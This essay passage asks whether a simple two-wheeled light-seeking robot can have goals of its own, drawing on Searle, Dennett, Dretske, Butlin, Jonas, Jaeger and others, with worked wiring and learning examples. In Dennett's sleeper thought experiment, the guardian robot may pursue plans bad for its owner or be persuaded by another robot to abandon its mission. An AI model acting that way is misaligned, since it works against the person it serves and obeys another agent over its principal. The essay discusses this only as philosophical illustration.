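This objection relies on a distinction the philosopher John Searle drew between *derived* and *original* intentionality. The word "lamp" on a box has derived intentionality, since it is about lamps only because English speakers use it that way. A shopper's thought about a lamp has original intentionality, which Searle calls *intrinsic*, because it needs nobody to interpret it. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle discusses people who say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thinks they talk this way because tools extend human purposes, and that the door understands nothing in the sense in which he understands English.

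Searle later added a third category, *as-if* intentionality. A dry lawn that someone calls thirsty has no thirst of any kind, though it behaves a little like something that does. The robot's voltages are more like the lawn than the word on the box, because nobody uses them to say anything. Searle would probably conclude that the robot doesn't have even a borrowed goal.

The robot's goal can also differ from the engineer's purpose. Suppose he wants a robot that hides from light but crosses the wires by accident. The robot turns to face lamps, and turns back to them after a knock, although nobody wanted it to. His soldering caused the goal, but he never had that goal himself, so the robot can't have borrowed it from him. In the thin sense, then, the robot's goal depends on its wiring and surroundings, whatever anybody intended. Whether the robot is doing what he meant it to do still depends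 on his intentions.

### The sleeper and the genes

Dennett agrees that artefacts have only derived intentionality, but he thinks the same is true of people. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. If the capsule stays in one place, somebody may build a motorway there, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry it around. For centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other sleepers' robots. Nobody is awake to guide it, so it must make its own plans, some of which may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. If artefacts can have only derived goals, this robot's goals are derived too, however clever its plans.

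He then compares the robot with living bodies, which the biologist Richard Dawkins describes as survival machines for genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot look after themselves from moment to moment. So if the robot's goals are derived because it exists for the sleeper's benefit, our goals are derived from those of our genes. Such goals can stop serving their original purpose, as when people use contraception.

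Dennett recognises the obvious difficulty that genes have no purposes to pass on. He replies that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without anything representing that reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. *The Biological plausibility of Dennett's Account* objects that he misunderstands how natural selection works, and *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that he fails to show that thoughts lack original content.

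The critics have a point about the word "derived", because a shopper's thought can't get its meaning from molecules that mean nothing. But if natural selection has no intentionality, ours arose from something without it, so a maker's purposes aren't the only possible source of goals. The important question is then what the finished thing is like. Searle accepts that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he denies only that running a program is enough. Dennett's comparison therefore doesn't show that the two-wheeled robot has goals of its own, but it weakens the argument that the robot can't have them because somebody built it.

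### What has to explain a movement

Fred Dretske, in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), looks for the difference in what explains a movement. "The thinking must explain the doing," he writes in a passage that Bauer (2007) quotes in *Normativity without Artifice*. It isn't enough for a thing to both think and move. His contrasting example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say that it does this to attract pollinators, but Dretske objects that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

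Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an action:

1. The system has an internal state that varies with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state varies with that feature.

A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking then brings food, which strengthens the link between that state and pecking, so the state causes the pecking because it indicates that red pellets are in view.

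The robot meets only the first condition. Its left reading is higher when there is a light on its left, but it didn't learn to turn left as a result. A higher left reading speeds up the right wheel because an engineer knew what the reading would indicate and ran the wires accordingly. The link between the reading and the light helps explain the wiring only through the engineer's knowledge. On Dretske's account, then, the robot's turn is not its own action.

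An engineer could build a version to which this objection doesn't apply. Suppose each photocell has a wire to both motors, and every wire adds 0.01 metres per second for each unit of light. The crossed and straight wires cancel out, so the robot drives straight ahead, apart from small turns that it makes at random. It also has a solar panel on its back. If the panel's output rises after a turn, a circuit strengthens by 0.001 whichever pair of wires favours turning that way in that light. After ten successful turns toward the lamp, the crossed wires are at 0.02 and the straight ones still at 0.01. With light readings of 6 on the left and 4 on the right,

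turning rate = (0.02 − 0.01) × (6 − 4) / 0.10 = 0.2 radians per second

The robot now turns left because turning toward the brighter side has led to good results in its own past. It seems to meet all three of Dretske's conditions.

Dennett asks why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design can set up the same link. One could answer that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying, and it assumes that they aren't agents. The learning condition also has awkward results for animals. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything. Dretske was willing to say that no beliefs are innate, so on his view the chick wouldn't be acting on a belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also pointed out that training has no clear end, so it is hard to say when mistakes become possible.

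Butlin agrees that learning is required but finds Dretske's conditions too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, learned to produce the label "panda" when its internal state indicated a panda, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin argues that it lacks sensitivity to how its outputs change its later inputs, and that an agent must learn to do things because of what they make possible afterwards.

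One common method for learning of this kind estimates the value of each action in each situation, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of

reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

where γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot has to turn toward a lamp, which brings no charge, and then drive onto a charging plate, which brings a reward of 1. Both estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and each correction is half the error. On the first run, the value of driving onto the plate rises to 0.5, but the value of turning stays at zero. On the second run, the value of turning rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23, because it leads to something the robot has already found worthwhile. A robot that came with the right route built in would make the same movements, but on this view it wouldn't be an agent.

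### Machines that surprise their designers

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines the claim that a machine's agency is always derived from its designer's. He begins with an argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held in 1981 that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming one means thinking "I shall do this". Knowing facts about oneself in the third person isn't enough for that thought, because one may not recognise that the facts are about oneself. Oedipus can demand that somebody find the killer of Laius without realising that he is that killer. Baker concluded that no amount of information processing could give a machine a first-person point of view.

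Berkich thinks this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it might not escape the sabre-toothed tiger. Davidson's theory requires only a suitable belief and desire, and the belief can be about the agent without the agent thinking of itself as "I". This reply is convincing for the caveman but not for the two-wheeled robot, which has no beliefs or desires of the kind Davidson required.

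Berkich's other reply is more useful here. He describes a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk, so whoever cuts the disk decides every turn. Machines with sensors are different because they collect information that their designers didn't have. Other machines change their own rules by learning, or run programs that developed through random variation and the removal of failures. His main example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose the destination, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. He calls this forming intentions in the crudest sense, but says it would take further argument to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires at all.

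The two-wheeled robot is also unlike the toy car, since nothing in its wiring specifies where the lamp is. Its engineer could be on another continent and not know which way it is turning. But the engineer chose what it turns toward, just as mission control chose where the rovers were going. Someone can choose a machine's goal without being able to predict its movements. Sensing gives a machine some independence in how it pursues a goal. For the goal to be the machine's own, it seems that the machine's own activity must help determine what it pursues, as learning sometimes does.

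### What counts as a mistake

Suppose someone swaps the robot's two light wires, so that each photocell speeds up the wheel on its own side. Like Braitenberg's Vehicle 2a, the robot now turns away from the light, and if we knock it off course, it turns away again. It might be malfunctioning, or working properly with a different goal.

If *design* determines the robot's goals, we have to ask what somebody wants the robot for. Dennett gives a similar example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Panama once issued a coin of the same size, weight and metal, so a company could ship the machine there and use it unaltered. Accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake in the United States but correct in Panama, where accepting a quarter becomes the mistake. This changes because the machine's owners now want it to detect a different coin.

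A different kind of answer is based on *selection history*. According to a widely held theory in the philosophy of biology, a part's function is the effect for which selection preserved earlier parts of its kind. A hand-built robot has no such history, but robots would have one if an automatic factory copied whichever ones were still running after a month. If the charging plates were under lamps, crossed wires would spread through the population because they lead robots to the plates. Under this theory, a robot accidentally built with straight wires would then be malfunctioning.

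*Present organisation* means how the robot works now, regardless of how it came to work that way. On this answer, the robot with swapped wires has the goal of facing away from the light. The table compares the three answers in four cases of a robot that flees light.

| Case | Design | Selection history | Present organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician swaps a factory robot's wires by mistake | Malfunction | Malfunction | Goal of facing away |
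| The owner swaps them to get a robot that finds shade | Working properly | Malfunction | Goal of facing away |
| The wires are straight because of a copying error that spread when the lamps began to overheat robots | Malfunction | Working properly | Goal of facing away |
| Lightning fuses scrap metal into a robot with straight wires | No standard | No standard | Goal of facing away |

The owner's case depends on what we mean by selection. Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, says that the vending machine acquires its new function as soon as someone chooses it for that job. If that counts as selection, the robot works properly as soon as its owner swaps the wires. On the narrower reading in the table, the robot's function is to flee light only after the factory has made more copies of it because it does so.

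The lightning case is a version of Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a living man that forms by chance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* presents him as a problem for theories that say what a mental state is about depends partly on history. Swampman laughs when we tickle him, but on these theories his states are not yet about anything. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. We can find out which heading the robot made by lightning returns to without asking about its past, but nothing in the scrap heap makes it true that it *should* return to that heading.

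Even a selection history may not give an exact standard. If someone tosses a lead pellet at a frog, the frog may swallow it. The signal from its eye was wrong if it meant "fly" and correct if it meant "small dark moving thing". Both descriptions fit the signal's role in feeding the frog's ancestors. Here too, Dennett thinks no further fact has to settle which description is right.

A robot can be in error in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can be away from the state it tends to restore, as when a knock turns it off course, or it can be restoring the wrong state, as the technician who swapped the wires by mistake would say. The way the robot is currently built explains the first kind of error without reference to a designer, because the circuit itself reduces the error. But nothing in an ordinary robot makes the swapped wires a mistake, so that standard has to come from a designer or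 a history.

The learning robot, by contrast, can recover from having its photocells swapped. If we swap them after it has learned to face the lamp, it turns away at first. But its random turns toward the lamp still raise the panel's output, and they now strengthen the straight wires. After ten successful turns the two pairs of wires are equally strong, and after a few more the robot faces the lamp again. Its present organisation therefore includes a standard by which the swap was an error, and a way to correct it. This is perhaps the best reason to take Dretske's emphasis on learning seriously. However, the engineer chose the panel's output as the thing to increase, so one could still ask whether that goal belongs to the robot or the engineer.

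### The argument from need

Jonas thought that feedback and correction could not settle whose goals a machine pursues. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), he objected to the 1943 account of purpose by Wiener and his colleagues, on which a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own. He argued that they had confused carrying out a purpose with having one. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an animal has to keep going to stay alive, so it acts from need, and Jonas thought that without need it would have nothing to care about.

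Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this reasoning to robots in "Enactive Artificial Intelligence" (2009). Many researchers had hoped that giving a program a body, so that its movements affected what it sensed, would make the world meaningful to it. Froese and Ziemke replied that a loop between sensing and moving isn't enough. Such a robot's failures matter to its designers, but nothing in the robot's way of existing makes them matter to the robot. They proposed that to have its own perspective, a robot would have to produce its own identity as a system and be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense.

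In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) contrasts organisms with algorithms by where their goals come from. An organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, but says that their goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside", even when the algorithms are in robotic bodies. The two-wheeled robot doesn't run an algorithm, but an engineer chose its wiring, so Jaeger's point seems to apply to it too.

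However, outside origin can't be the whole explanation. Parents may make a child take up the violin against her will, and twenty years later playing well may be one of her dearest goals. That goal is now her own, even though it came from outside. Jaeger could reply that she was already an agent when she adopted it, and that her other goals gave her reasons to. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on what she was like rather than on where the goal came from.

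In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) thinks that real motivation must arise from a system's own physics. He is writing mainly about digitally simulated agents. A computer must suppress the random fluctuations in its circuits to preserve its code, while a living thing uses such fluctuations to produce its behaviour. He compares a program to a sign made of burning letters. A fire spreads by itself, but the sign's message depends only on the shape someone gave the letters, and anything else that glowed could display the same message.

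This doesn't rule out the two-wheeled robot as a simulation, since its voltages drive its motors directly, but its fluctuations contribute nothing to what it seeks. Kiefer also concludes that giving an agent the goal of keeping itself within safe limits wouldn't be enough if a fixed program still governed everything it did. People can change even some of their basic drives, for example by changing their habits. The two-wheeled robot can't change what it seeks at all, and the learning robot can't change its preference for a higher output from the panel.

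In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out that a flame, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but the norms behind this stability have different origins. A thermostat gets its purpose from a user or designer, while each part of an organism has a purpose because it helps maintain the whole that keeps that part working. They say this difference isn't enough on its own to tell organisms from machines. They also distinguish goal-directedness from agency. They define goal-directedness as maintaining the conditions for one's own survival. Agency also requires adjusting one's interactions with the world in anticipation of what may happen. By these definitions, the two-wheeled robot has neither, even though it corrects its heading.

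Most of these arguments assume that a goal is a thing's own only if the thing's existence depends on pursuing it. Jonas, Froese and Ziemke, and Jaeger come closest to holding this view. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat such dependence as one condition among several, and Kiefer denies that agency is fundamentally a drive to preserve oneself at any cost.

### A robot that runs on the light it seeks

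To test the premise, suppose we connect a solar panel to the original robot's battery, leaving out the learning circuit. The robot uses 1 watt, and the panel supplies 0.2 watts for each unit of light. In a dark corner with 1 unit of light, the panel supplies only 0.2 watts, so the battery drains at 0.8 watts. If it holds 3,600 joules, it will last 75 minutes. Near the lamp, where the light averages 6 units, the panel supplies 1.2 watts and the battery charges, so facing the light now helps keep the robot running.

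A defender of the premise can reply, as with the charging plate, that a flat battery isn't death. So suppose we also replace the screws with electromagnets that hold the chassis, sensors and wheels together. When the battery runs out, the robot falls to pieces. It is now precarious, though it still doesn't make any of its parts.

The premise gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't imply that this robot's goal is its own. But if the goal still seems to be the engineer's, dependence alone isn't enough. The robot may need the right kind of dependence. If the owner threatened to smash an ordinary robot whenever it spent an hour facing away from the lamp, its existence would depend on facing the lamp too, but nobody would say that the threat had given it a goal of its own. The electromagnets come closer to the right kind of dependence than the owner's threat does, because the danger comes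 from how the robot itself works.

Another possible condition is that the device's needs should explain its steering. The robot with the electromagnets would drive just as readily toward a lamp whose light its panel couldn't use, and would fall apart beside it. This resembles Dretske's complaint about the scarlet gilia. But the same is true of some bacterial behaviour. In the 1960s, the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward certain chemicals even when it can't use them as food. One could reply that its ancestors usually benefited from this behaviour, but that explanation relies on selection history, which need was supposed to replace.

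If we added the learning circuit to the robot with the electromagnets, the robot would come to seek light because light had charged its battery, and it would fall apart if it stopped seeking light. Someone might still deny that the goal is the robot's own, insisting that the robot would also have to make its own parts. That may be right, but it is a separate premise. The argument from need was meant to explain *why* self-production matters to having goals, so its defenders can't just assume that self-production matters.

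If we swap the light wires on the robot that has electromagnets but no learning circuit, it drives into the dark and falls apart after about an hour and a quarter. Its present organisation gives it the goal of facing away from the light but also makes it need light to survive. According to the premise, facing away can't be the robot's own goal, because the robot's existence depends on failing to achieve it.

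### Living things that pursue what harms them

Living things also pursue goals that don't help them survive. A smoker who goes out in the rain for cigarettes has a goal that may shorten his life, but nobody would say the goal belongs to someone else. Kiefer discusses people who take drugs to stimulate the brain's reward system, which normally encourages behaviour that helps them survive. Addicts can plan carefully and overcome obstacles to get what is harming them. Many other goals, such as finishing a crossword, have nothing to do with survival. If a goal could be one's own only when one's existence depended on it, people would have few goals of their own.

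Jaeger mentions two exceptions to the rule that organisms aim to stay alive. The first is self-sacrifice, which he says in most cases benefits the organism's offspring, relatives or other members of its species. That benefit may explain why the behaviour evolved, but the animal that dies doesn't depend on the behaviour for its own existence. If the benefit to relatives is what makes the goal the animal's own, the argument no longer rests on the premise about the animal's own existence, and it comes close to Dennett's picture of bodies that serve their genes. The second exception is suicide, which Jaeger says takes considerable effort against an innate instinct to survive. But the effort only shows that another goal opposes this one, and two conflicting goals can both be a person's own.

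A defender therefore needs to revise the premise, and could say that a goal is a thing's own only if the thing depends on some of its own activity to stay in existence, whether or not it depends on pursuing that goal. The smoker meets this condition because he has to breathe and eat, so his wish for a cigarette can be his own. The revised premise is much more plausible, and it still excludes the original robot, which can sit inactive on a shelf for years.

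But the revised premise no longer explains what makes a *particular* goal one's own. Breathing keeps the smoker alive, but that doesn't explain why the wish for a cigarette is his when the twitch of his eyelid isn't a goal at all. The premise also can't exclude the goals of the robot with the electromagnets. Once that robot depends on its own activity, even its avoidance of loudspeakers meets the condition, although noise doesn't affect its battery.

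### Goals, ownership and interests

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a thing has a goal, that the goal is its own, and that the thing has interests that someone could harm. The original robot has a goal if correcting deviations from a state is enough for having one. Anyone who rejects that premise needs another account of goals. They can't reject it merely because an engineer did the wiring, since the robot whose wires the engineer crossed by accident corrects its heading just as well as any other.

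Whether the goal is the robot's own depends on what ownership requires. If it only requires that the robot's own parts make the corrections, the original robot qualifies. On Dretske's stricter view, the robot's own learning must explain why it behaves as it does, so only the learning robot qualifies. Those who argue from need also require the robot's existence to depend on its activity. Learning and need don't always occur together. A newly hatched cuckoo depends on its own activity but hasn't learned to roll the eggs out of the nest, while a learning robot that runs on mains power has learned to seek light but doesn't need it to keep running.

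Having interests takes more than having goals of one's own, because achieving a goal can be bad for the thing that has it, or do it no good, as the example of the smoker shows. A thing can also be harmed without having a goal of avoiding the harm. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a mouse does nothing to avoid it, but breathing it is still bad for the mouse. To say that falling apart would harm the robot, we need a premise about what makes anything good or bad *for* something.

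One such premise is that whatever keeps a living thing in existence is good for it. The philosopher Paul Taylor defended a view of this kind in *Respect for Nature* (1986), arguing that every organism, including plants, has a good of its own. Whether this extends to a machine depends on what matters about being alive. The robot with the electromagnets has a claim to interests if what matters is precariousness, but not if it is self-production.

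William James already doubted in 1890 that survival could provide a standard by itself. In a passage that Bauer quotes, James says we talk as if survival were an absolute end by which to judge an animal's reactions. He argues that, in purely physical terms, the reactions just happen to lead to survival or not, and neither outcome matters to the organs. The reactions become useful or harmful only when some intelligence, the animal's own or an onlooker's, treats survival as the aim. Bauer defends natural norms but thinks that anyone who believes in them has to answer such objections. If James is right, adding electromagnets to the robot makes light necessary for it but not good for it.

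James's mention of the animal's own intelligence suggests a different premise, that only something with a point of view can have interests. The philosopher Peter Singer bases interests on the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. He says that kicking a stone along the road isn't against its interests, because the stone can't suffer. By this standard, a mouse has interests. The robot's wiring gives no reason to think that it suffers, even when it is stuck in a dark corner or broken into pieces.
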